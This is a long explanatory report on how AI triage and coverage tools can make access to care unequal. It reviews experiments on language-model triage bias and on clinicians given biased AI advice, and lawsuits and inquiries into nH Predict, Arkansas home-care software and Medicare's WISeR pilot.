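The wording of clinical notes can produce a gap between groups even if a model ignores race. The size of the gap is the difference in how often the wording appears in each group's notes, multiplied by its effect on the advice. Suppose a sentence expressing doubt lowers a patient's chance of a referral by 20 percentage points, and doctors write such a sentence in 10% of notes about group B and 5% of notes about group A. Group B's referral rate will then be one point lower than group A's, but each patient with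 the sentence in their notes will be 20 points less likely to be referred. A test that changed only the patient's race would miss this gap because the wording would stay the same.

In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) tested whether 32 details about patients, such as insurance, housing and missed appointments, affected AI triage. Zhang added a favourable or unfavourable version of each detail to 220 emergency records and asked GPT-4o mini to rate severity. For about three quarters of the details, the two versions led to significantly different ratings.

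Arrival by ambulance made the model rate patients as more urgent. In the hospital's records, White patients were more likely to have come by ambulance than Black patients whose condition was equally severe. The model would therefore tend to give White patients priority, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found when they changed the patient's race. Zhang didn't measure the size of the resulting gap. If, for example, 40% of White patients and 30% of Black patients came by ambulance, and arriving that way raised a patient's urgency rating by 0.2 levels, the average gap would be 0.02 levels, about the size of the smallest gap in the experiment with teams.

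Some of the 32 details treated as irrelevant could properly change how quickly a nurse wants a patient seen, including drug use, a hospital stay within the past two weeks and fear of a violent partner. The ambulance sentence also mentions a delay in finding transport, which could suggest that the patient has got worse.

### Young women with headaches

In recent models, the largest differences in advice are between male and female patients. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models descriptions of a patient with a persistent headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, changing only the age and gender. Each model answered 30 times per version. The table shows how often the models sent young patients to the emergency department.

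| Model | Young women | Young men |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7% | 67% |

At age 65, the difference disappeared. For young women, the models tended to diagnose idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain that mainly affects women of childbearing age, and recommend an ordinary appointment. For men, they still listed a brain tumour as a possible cause.

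The models were using a real medical pattern, so the difference in diagnosis is partly justified, but the difference in urgency is much harder to defend. Suppose 100 young men and 300 young women have these symptoms, and 20 in each group have a tumour. The chance of a tumour is 20% for a man and about 7% for a woman, but 7% is still high enough to need a prompt scan. If the models send only the men to hospital, 20 women with tumours have to wait. Intracranial hypertension can also permanently damage sight.

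Wong tested only one set of symptoms. Thirty answers about the same invented patient show how consistently a model responds to that patient, but they don't show how often women in general would get less urgent advice. Sex and race may also interact, which tests that change one characteristic at a time can miss. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) examined triage for combinations of the two in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*.

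### Advice for patients at home

People also ask chatbots whether they need to see a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reports a January 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, on 39 medical situations. The researchers varied the patient's race, gender and barriers to getting care. In cases that clearly needed a doctor within two days or sooner, the service advised too little urgency in 17.0% of answers for Black patients and 14.3% for the others. The rates for women and men were also 17.0% and 14.3%, respectively. Patients who mentioned a barrier to care were advised too little urgency slightly less often than those who didn't.

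None of these differences was statistically significant, but the test could easily have missed an important one. For race, the data are consistent with odds of a dangerous answer anywhere from about half to more than seven times as high. Of the 35 answers that weren't urgent enough, 28 concerned a single asthma attack, so the comparison provides little evidence about other illnesses. The researchers compared patients described as Black with patients whose race they left out, and never described a patient as White.

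The asthma case shows how a service can treat groups similarly and still keep people from care. The patient needed to go to an emergency department, but in 28 of 32 answers ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It recognised the four more obvious emergencies, such as a stroke, every time.

### Plans for nursing care

Language models also write care plans, and these plans can affect access if staff use them to decide what help a patient gets. For *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases* (2025), researchers had GPT-4 write 9,600 nursing plans for a heart patient who had become angry after a nurse failed to insert a drip. The researchers varied the patient's sex, age, income, education and home area.

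Plans for low-income patients were 10% less likely to suggest changes to the patient's surroundings. Plans for older patients were 33% more likely to cover pain management and 62% more likely to mention family support. Two senior nurses rated a sample of 500 plans. Those for city patients scored about 0.2 points higher for completeness on a five-point scale, but slightly lower for safety.

More family support could mean that a daughter does work that a paid carer would otherwise do, but the study doesn't show whether this would happen. Its one scenario is a difficult moment on a ward, so it is weak evidence about how models would describe someone's need for long-term care at home.

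### When more urgent care isn't better

The same patient could gain from one of these biases and lose from another. If the patterns in Omar's study combined, a poor Black patient might see a doctor sooner than a rich White patient with the same symptoms, but then be less likely to get a scan. Combining the two effects into a single measure of bias would hide the possibility that the patient missed a scan they needed.

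Giving one patient priority in a queue also makes others wait longer, as on the kidney waiting list. Wang and colleagues argue that their result is harmful for this reason, even though it favours a group that has often received too little care. They add that unnecessary tests and admissions can hurt the patients who receive them.

However, if nurses underrate the urgency of Black patients' conditions, a model that rates it slightly higher might partly correct the error. Zhang cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which Black men were 41% more likely than White women to get a triage rating that was too low.

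But adjusting for race would be as crude here as in the bowel cancer example, because it would also move up patients whom the nurse had rated correctly. It could still be justified if Black patients' records systematically understated how ill they were. Counterfactual tests can't show whether this is so, because they rely on the written record being equally accurate for everyone. Researchers would have to check whether Black patients deteriorate more often than White patients who get the same rating when race isn't used.

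Mental health referrals are even harder to classify. They can give people care they have wanted for years, or distract doctors from a physical illness. They might also affect later visits. In Jarrett's experiment, a history of psychiatric emergencies made models less likely to put a deteriorating patient first. An unnecessary referral is much less serious than a psychiatric emergency, but if it left a similar label in the record, it could lower the patient's priority at the next visit.

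### Invented cases and real waiting rooms

The tests of newer models tend to use fewer cases. The table counts each underlying case once, no matter how many versions the researchers made of it.

| Test | Models | Underlying cases |
|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues, earlier version | GPT-4o and eight others, run in 2024 | 500 invented |
| Zhang | GPT-4o mini, from 2024 | 220 real visits |
| Wang and colleagues | Five open models from 2024 and 2025 | 120 real visits |
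| *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* | GPT-5-mini | 39 invented |
| Huang and colleagues | Nine models from 2025 and 2026 | 4 invented |
| Wong | Three models, tested in 2026 | 1 invented |

None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026, so a hospital can't assume that results from GPT-4o apply to the model it is buying. Newer models won't necessarily be fairer, since Wong found very large gaps in models that were only months old. Jarrett's team, whose results also varied by model, recommends testing each model against the outcomes of past patients.

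AI advice about a written case also doesn't determine the care a patient receives. In an emergency department, a nurse can see that a patient is grey and sweating, and may or may not follow the model's advice. The effect of a rating also depends on how busy the department is. Moving from triage level 3 to level 2 may shorten a patient's wait by hours when the department is crowded, but make no difference when it is quiet.

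*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage, including studies of older kinds of model. The findings on equity were projections that depended on assumptions, not observations of who received care. In 2025, Omar's team said it planned to pilot models in hospitals to measure their effects.

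## Experiments with clinicians who receive biased advice

When a person makes the final decision, a model's bias affects patients only if that person acts on the model's advice. Suppose a model recommends referral for 80 of 100 sick patients in group A and 60 of 100 in group B. Doctors who follow the advice exactly reproduce the 20-point gap. If doctors also refer half of the patients the model missed in each group, they refer 90 and 80, and the gap falls to 10 points. But doctors who know group A's symptoms better might refer 10 of the 20 missed patients in group A and only 5 of the 40 in group B. The totals would then be 90 and 65, so more sick patients in both groups would be referred than with the model's advice alone, but the gap would grow to 25 points.

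### An instruction or a flag

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether biased advice changes who gets medical help. The participants were 438 clinicians, recruited by emailing hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 people who weren't clinicians. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line about men having a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether a summary described the man as White or Black, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

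One group of participants got no advice. The others got advice from GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers had trained either to treat all the men alike or to recommend the police more often for Black and Muslim men. Training on 2,000 short sentences was enough to create the bias. Some of them received the advice as an instruction to call for police or medical help. Others saw only a flag for risk of violence, which appeared whenever the instruction would have been to call the police.

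The table gives the odds ratios for clinicians. In the first two columns of figures, a number above 1 means clinicians called the police more often for Black or Muslim men. The last column shows how much advice to call the police raised the odds that they did.

| Advice | Black compared with White | Muslim compared with religion not mentioned | Effect of advice to call police |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | – |
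| Unbiased instruction | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74 |
| Biased instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.82 |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Only the biased instructions led to significant gaps between the men. If clinicians called the police for 30% of White men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40% of Black men in the same situation. The biased instructions affected non-clinicians similarly, with odds ratios of 1.55 for Black men and 1.72 for Muslim men, so clinical experience did not obviously protect against the bias.

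The flag's advantage is less certain for race than for religion, because the difference between 1.54 and 1.12 could easily be due to chance. The last column is better evidence that wording matters, because clinicians tended to follow biased instructions, while biased flags had no detectable effect on them.

The clinicians seem to have ignored all of the biased model's flags rather than picking out the wrong ones. Adam and colleagues suggest that the model recommended calling the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. Clinicians might have kept trusting a model with a subtler bias. When a model is right, clinicians who ignore its flags lose useful information.

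Without advice, neither clinicians nor non-clinicians showed a significant bias against Black or Muslim men. This may not hold outside the survey, because the summaries stated race and religion explicitly. The researchers acknowledge that a name or a voice might have brought out biases that these descriptions didn't.

### An explanation that reveals the error

Explanations are another proposed safeguard, because clinicians who can see what a prediction is based on may notice when that basis is wrong. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make their models' logic open to this kind of review.

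*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested how biased AI predictions affected the diagnoses made by 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians reviewed cases of acute respiratory failure, including each patient's symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps marking the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on.

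Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with heat maps. Adding heat maps to the biased predictions improved accuracy by about two points, which was not statistically significant, although the data are consistent with a benefit of up to seven points.

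These results are averages over all the cases, but they suggest how large a gap between groups could become. If a hospital's model were sound for younger patients but biased for those over 80, and both groups were equally hard to diagnose, clinicians would correctly diagnose about 76% of the younger patients and 62% of the older ones. With heat maps, the figures would be about 77% and 64%, so the gap would hardly change. If a doctor mistook an older patient's heart failure for pneumonia, the patient could get antibiotics and miss the heart treatment he needs.

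Clinicians who knew how to read the heat maps could see the error. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a patient without pneumonia for whom the map highlighted areas outside the lungs. The model was using signs of age, such as bone density, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. To catch the mistake, a clinician had to realise that bones reveal age and that a model might use age as a shortcut. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two thirds of the participants didn't know AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Teaching clinicians about this bias might make heat maps more useful.

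### When the advice is equally good for everyone

Doctors could also create a gap by taking the same advice more readily for some patients than for others. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) looked for this among 50 US physicians. Half were randomly assigned to watch a video of a White man describing chest pain and half to watch a Black woman, both actors reading the same script. The physicians answered four questions about triage, risk and treatment, received help from GPT-4 and could then change their answers.

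Average scores rose from 47% to 65% for the White man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman. Both gains were about 18 points, so the gap in the woman's favour barely changed. An earlier study with the same videos found bias in doctors' decisions, and it is unclear why the results differed. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was observing them.

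The triage question directly concerns access. The right answer was to give aspirin and send the patient to an emergency department, but only 12% of the physicians chose it at first. Another 62% wanted a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have asked the patient to come back in a week. Much of the improvement after GPT-4's advice was on this question.

The trial gives some reassurance that doctors don't use good advice only when the patient is a White man. But only 25 physicians were assigned to each version of the patient, so the trial could have missed a moderate difference in how they used the advice. The advice also didn't favour either patient, so the trial can't show whether physicians would have resisted biased advice.

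In a larger experiment, equally accurate advice had unequal effects. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024), doctors in 39 countries diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. The main analysis covers 296 dermatologists and 350 primary care doctors. They named up to three possible diseases for each photograph, then saw a model's suggestion and decided whether to use it. The original model was right 47% of the time, with similar accuracy across skin tones. The researchers corrected many of its mistakes to make a second version that was right 84% of the time.

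Without help, dermatologists and primary care doctors were both less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, by three to five points depending on the measure. The 47% model raised dermatologists' accuracy on the eight main diseases from 27% to 36%, counting only their leading diagnosis, and primary care doctors' accuracy from 13% to 22%. But it widened the primary care doctors' gap between light and dark skin by about five points. Their accuracy on dark skin must still have risen, since the average gain was nine points, but it rose less than their accuracy on light skin. The dermatologists' gap didn't grow significantly.

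Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. Suppose a model correctly names 20 diseases that a doctor missed on light skin and 20 that he missed on dark skin. If he recognises 10 of the correct diagnoses on light skin but only 5 on dark skin, his patients with light skin benefit twice as much, even though the model is equally accurate on both. In the experiment, primary care doctors who saw mostly or only White patients were seven percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin before they saw the advice.

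Primary care doctors were also 4.4 percentage points more likely to refer patients with dark skin to a dermatologist than patients with light skin, which might make up for some missed diagnoses. For cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare and potentially fatal cancer, both dermatologists and primary care doctors recommended a biopsy less often on dark skin. The doctors made these choices before seeing the model's suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show whether AI would change them.

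Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, got a more hopeful result with a better model. Its suggestions were right about 79% of the time and raised the accuracy of 153 primary care doctors by 21.5 points. The gap in the doctors' accuracy between light and dark skin fell from 4.6 points to 2.9. Xu and colleagues report that the 84% model in the earlier experiment also narrowed the gap, and argue that the effect on fairness depends on how accurate the advice is.

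That is plausible, because a doctor who always followed a perfect model would be right about every patient. With a weaker model, doctors have to separate good suggestions from bad ones, which is harder on skin they rarely see. But the fall from 4.6 to 2.9 points is weak evidence, because neither gap was statistically significant and the change could easily be due to chance.

### Why bad advice did more harm in some experiments

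Xu and colleagues also found that wrong suggestions hardly affected the primary care doctors, and concluded that medical expertise protected them. A simpler explanation is that the doctors had few correct diagnoses for wrong suggestions to change, because their leading diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI.

Bad advice did more harm where people would otherwise have been right. Xu's team also asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and they were right about 70% of the time. Wrong suggestions with an explanation written by a language model lowered their accuracy by 21 percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms. When the suggested rating was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists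 and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

The design of the mammogram study suggests how doctors could come to trust a biased model, although the study didn't compare patient groups. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct. Doctors would come to trust a model that is accurate for most of their hospital's patients in the same way, and they might then follow it for the group it gets wrong.

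Small choices in presentation also changed how people used advice. In Groh's experiment, doctors could click a button to make the model's suggestion their leading diagnosis. They used it nine percentage points less often when it was at the bottom of the list instead of the top. Because the model was often right, their leading diagnoses also became less accurate. Xu's team varied whether participants saw the AI's suggestion before or after giving their own diagnosis. Final accuracy was about the same, but when primary care doctors saw the suggestion first along with a written explanation, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points. When a task is this hard, that measure exaggerates dependence on the AI, because it also counts doctors who ignored the AI and got the same cases wrong on their own.

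None of these experiments compared hurried clinicians with unhurried ones. Adam's team discarded responses from people who finished the survey in under five minutes, which sensibly removes careless answers, but emergency staff may have to decide much faster. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* says that clinicians often rely on AI too much when under heavy mental load, so the online experiments may understate how much biased advice influences them.

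### Alerts in real clinics

There is much less evidence from ordinary practice. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 review that found 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, of which only 19 were prospective randomised trials using real patients' data.

In *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues (2026) studied the alerts that a record system shows during an appointment, such as vaccine reminders, which are simpler than AI advice. Their data covered 2.8 million alerts and 512 clinicians at primary care clinics in a New York health system. Clinicians saw six or seven alerts per visit and acted on about 15% of them, and they did so slightly less often later in the working day.

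After accounting for the alert and the clinician, the researchers found no significant difference by patients' race in how clinicians responded. But relative to preventive care alerts, medication alerts were less than half as likely to appear for Black patients as for White patients. Some of this difference may be appropriate, since patients have different illnesses and take different medicines, and the study couldn't establish who needed each alert. If some of the missing alerts were needed, clinicians who responded to alerts in the same way for every patient would still have given those patients less care.

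### What a human reviewer can correct

These experiments suggest that giving a person the final say doesn't make a biased model safe. The clinicians in Adam's experiment showed no significant bias on their own, but their decisions became biased when they received biased instructions. Removing the model wouldn't necessarily be fairer, because doctors working alone also miss more disease in some groups. In Groh's experiment, even the model that widened the gap between groups helped doctors diagnose more patients correctly.

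How much a reviewer can correct depends partly on which patients they see. In the nurse programme, a reviewer who reads only the files of the 300 selected patients can remove a name but can't find a sick patient ranked 301st. Letting reviewers add names may not be enough. Doctors in the care management programme could enrol patients with lower scores, but they hardly changed the share of enrolled patients who were Black. Reviewers may also have little freedom to disagree, for instance if an insurer tells its staff to follow a prediction.

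A hospital could ask clinicians for their own judgement before showing them the model's advice, which would at least leave a record of where the two differ. It could also have them read a random sample of the files that the model didn't flag. In the earlier example, with 1,000 patients in each group, 20 of the 830 unflagged people in group A are sick, compared with 40 of the 850 in group B. A sample of 100 files from each group would contain about two sick patients from group A and five from group B. That difference could easily be chance, so clinicians would have to read most of the files for the hospital to be reasonably sure that the model was missing more sick people in group B.

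## Court cases and official records on coverage and home care

Hospitals use risk scores mostly to decide who gets an extra service, whereas an insurer or a public programme can use a prediction to end care that a patient already has. Lawsuits and official inquiries into such decisions concern real patients, and a court can order a company to hand over documents that researchers never see. But most of these lawsuits and inquiries examine whether people lost care, not whether some groups lost more than others. An insurer that wrongly refuses one in five requests from every group harms many people without making access less equal.

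### What nH Predict estimates

About half of people eligible for Medicare get it through a private insurer, an arrangement called Medicare Advantage. After a stroke or a broken hip, a patient may need several weeks of daily nursing or therapy in a nursing facility. The insurer pays only while the patient needs that level of care.

nH Predict estimates how long that will be. It belongs to naviHealth, which began reviewing nursing facility stays for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019 and became part of UnitedHealth Group in 2020. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit against the company, the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of six million earlier patients, then estimates a length of stay and a discharge date. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery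 Responses* (2026) adds that it also estimates how much function the patient will regain, the risk of a return to hospital and the help needed at home.

A tool like this could easily have label bias, because the time past patients stayed is not always the time they needed. Suppose patients in groups A and B both need 30 days to walk safely again, but half of group B used to leave after 20 days because they couldn't afford to stay longer. The average stay was 30 days in group A and 25 in group B. If a patient's living situation indicates their group, the tool will predict 25 days for a new patient in group B who needs 30. Nobody has shown that nH Predict makes this mistake, and the lawsuit is unlikely to settle the question.

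### What the plaintiffs allege and the insurer denies

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in the lawsuit, which began in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023.

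In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company admits that Lokken had these injuries and that it did not cover his care after the denial. It disputes the main allegations about the tool:

| Question | Plaintiffs | UnitedHealth |
|---|---|---|
| Who ends coverage? | The tool, in place of doctors | Physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria without relying on the tool |
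| Can staff depart from the prediction? | Managers aimed to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined staff who deviated | Denies this |
| How often is the tool wrong? | 90% of the time | Denies this |
| Can patients see the tool's report? | Staff refuse, calling it proprietary | Denies this |

The widely repeated 90% figure is the share of appealed denials that the plaintiffs believe are reversed. It is not an error rate in the usual sense, since it covers only denials that patients appeal, and patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but that number comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces, which are a different kind of insurance.

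Potter gives better figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole. In 2023, insurers denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Reviewers therefore found about 10% of all denials to be wrong, but the true share could be far higher, since nobody re-examined the 88% that weren't appealed. These figures cover every kind of care and every insurer, so they can't show how often nH Predict is wrong.

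Differences in who appeals could also make access unequal, even when wrongful denials are equally common across groups. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies care to 100 patients in each of two groups, and 80% of appeals succeed. If 20 patients in group A appeal and only 5 in group B do, 16 people in group A get their care back, compared with 4 in group B. Someone recovering from a stroke who has no relative to make the phone calls is unlikely to appeal.

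Even if UnitedHealth's account is true, nH Predict's predictions could affect how long a patient stays in a facility. Care coordinators, who are nurses or therapists, can approve care but not deny it. They use nH Predict to help choose when to next check whether the patient still needs the facility, and they refer doubtful cases to a physician. If a prediction leads a coordinator to check on day 14 instead of day 21, the patient could lose coverage a week earlier, even if the physician never looked at the prediction. UnitedHealth says that coordinators set these dates using their own clinical judgement.

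### Where the nH Predict case stands

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two remaining claims concern the insurance contract, mainly whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

The *Order* (2026) issued in March by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota requires the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement and how the company's AI review board supervised it. But the company can withhold the tool's data, rules and source code, because the court was not persuaded that they were relevant to a contract claim. A researcher testing the tool for bias would want that material, or at least the tool's predictions and records of how patients later recovered.

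The plaintiffs' view of what they lost also makes a comparison between groups less likely. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), they argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the review process they were promised. On that theory, a member who never needed a nursing facility lost money too, and the court doesn't have to work out which patients lost care. As an alternative, the plaintiffs propose damages for the broken contract terms themselves.

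By September 2026, no court had ruled on whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage, and none had allowed the plaintiffs to represent other members as a class. The magistrate judge's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a class and a trial-ready date of December 2027. Those dates may slip, because in September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth add a new defence, gave the plaintiffs' experts more time and asked both sides to propose other changes to the schedule.

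The surviving claims don't require anyone to compare patients by race, income or disability. In the *Joint Status Report* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that nH Predict relies on "surface-level patient demographic information". This allegation is about the tool's inputs, and it would be evidence of unequal access only if the predictions were too short more often, or by more days, for some groups than for others.

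### The Senate's figures on denials

In October 2024, the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee published *Refusal of Recovery*, an investigation of UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. It concerned post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation that patients receive after leaving hospital. UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of requests for this care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for nursing facilities alone was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019.

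The rise in denials is well documented, but its cause is unclear. According to the Minnesota court's order, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Because it introduced both together, the figures can't separate the tool's effect from the effect of bringing in a new company with its own reviewers and managers. The increase from 10.9% is also measured from 2020, when nH Predict was already in use and insurers had relaxed some of their checks because of the pandemic.

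The investigation's denial rates are for prior authorisation requests. UnitedHealth says its physicians have never relied on nH Predict to deny these requests, and that care coordinators have not used it for any part of the reviews since May 2023. This does not establish how coordinators used it in 2022, when the denial rate was highest.

Humana denied requests for post-acute care at more than 16 times its overall denial rate, according to the software company Kaizen Automation's summary of the investigation. This ratio depends on how often an insurer denies other requests, as well as how often it denies post-acute care. If two insurers each deny 16% of post-acute requests, but one denies 1% of all requests and the other 4%, their ratios are 16 and 4. An insurer can therefore raise its ratio by making doctors ask permission for many routine services that it nearly always approves.

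People who need post-acute care tend to be older and more disabled than other patients, so strict review of this one service affects them most. But the investigation compared insurers, years and types of care, and showing unequal access would have required comparing patients with the same needs, such as a poor and a rich patient recovering from the same operation.

### Home care in Arkansas

The clearest proven error comes from Arkansas, where Medicaid pays for helpers who bathe, dress and feed disabled and older people at home. Nurses used to assess each person and decide how many hours of help to allow. In 2016, the state gave that decision to an algorithm that used answers to a long questionnaire to sort people into groups, each with a set number of hours. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, had her help cut from 56 hours a week to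 32.

Some people sued, and the litigation revealed that the software did not properly account for diabetes and handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. Lecher reported that the cerebral palsy error produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly by giving them too few hours.

These mistakes made access unequal between people with different disabilities. If two people needed the same help with washing and eating, but only one had cerebral palsy, the software could give that person fewer hours because of the diagnosis. The software misapplied rules that people had written, so no learned representation or biased label was involved. Correcting the software would not have reversed all of the cuts. How many hours each group should get was partly a decision about how to spend a limited budget, so a correctly coded algorithm could still give everyone too little.

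The courts ruled on procedure. In 2017, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order temporarily blocking the new system, and in 2018 a state judge struck down the rule behind it because the state had not given the public proper notice. Neither ruling found discrimination or compared patients by race. Comparing them by income would have been little use because everyone in the programme had to have a low income to qualify.

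### The first results of WISeR

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required doctors to get permission before treating a patient. Since 1 January 2026, a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) has required permission for 13 kinds of service in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The services include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds.

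Private companies review the requests, and the government invited them to use AI. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) explains that a company can earn a share of what Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. A clinician must review every denial, and the company loses its payment for any case that the patient wins on appeal. This penalty works only if patients appeal, so a company risks the least money when it denies care to people who seldom do.

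The first study of the pilot found that it quickly reduced use of the targeted services. Neprash and Barnett compared the six pilot states with others over the first six months, according to *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026). Steroid injections fell by about 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%, with no significant change in services outside the pilot. The pilot is the most likely cause, because only the targeted services fell and *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University, 2026) describes the fall as immediate. Some of the decline might have happened anyway, since the government had chosen states where these procedures were unusually common.

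The effect on Medicare patients may be larger. As Levin-Scherz points out, the data also include patients with other insurance, who didn't need WISeR's permission. If half of the people who normally get these injections are in traditional Medicare, and the pilot affected nobody else, a 15% overall fall would mean a 30% fall among traditional Medicare patients.

It is less clear whether the patients were worse off. The pilot targets services that the government considers overused, and the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* says the study can't determine whether the lost care was necessary. The study also can't isolate the role of AI, because doctors may order fewer injections whenever they have to fill in a form first, whether a program or a person reads it.

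Figures from Texas suggest that many first answers were wrong or premature. The companies approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician had reviewed the refusals, according to a Washington Post report cited in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. The figures cover one state in the pilot's early months, and some of the requests approved only after review may have failed at first because of missing paperwork.

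The University of Washington's hospitals waited an average of 15 to 20 days for a decision, according to Cantwell in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, although the Medicare agency's limit is three days, or one day in urgent cases. In a survey covering 16 hospitals in the state, procedures that used to take about two weeks took four to eight weeks. One patient, a 78-year-old former mailman with severe back pain, was refused an injection on 4 March and approved for it on 30 March. Cantwell is a senator who opposes the pilot, and the hospitals also have reasons to dislike it.

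The government's letters support part of the complaint. Between January and March, the Medicare agency challenged four of the six companies over backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials, Hanson reports. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the letters by suing the agency. About 1,000 pages released earlier in the same lawsuit show widespread delays and denials and include reports of harm to patients, according to Cohen (2026) in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*. Doctors and patients give similar accounts in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026). The letters are stronger evidence than these individual stories because the agency that wrote them runs the pilot and has little reason to exaggerate its problems.

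None of these results are broken down by patients' race, income or disability. Unequal effects are plausible, since hospitals in Washington said they had added staff to deal with the requests, and a small clinic in a poor area may not be able to do the same. In June, Rep. DelBene's office (2026) asked the Medicare agency for each state's waiting times, approvals, dismissals and appeals. Those state-level numbers would show how much care people are losing, but not which patients are losing it.

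### What civil rights rules require

Hospitals and insurers that receive federal money already have a legal duty to look for discrimination in tools like these. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programmes. In May 2024, the US health department, HHS, published a rule in the Federal Register that applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers both software and paper triage flowcharts, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. Fierce Healthcare reports that the rule also covers health insurers.

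The rule prohibits discrimination and also requires organisations to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure a protected trait. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

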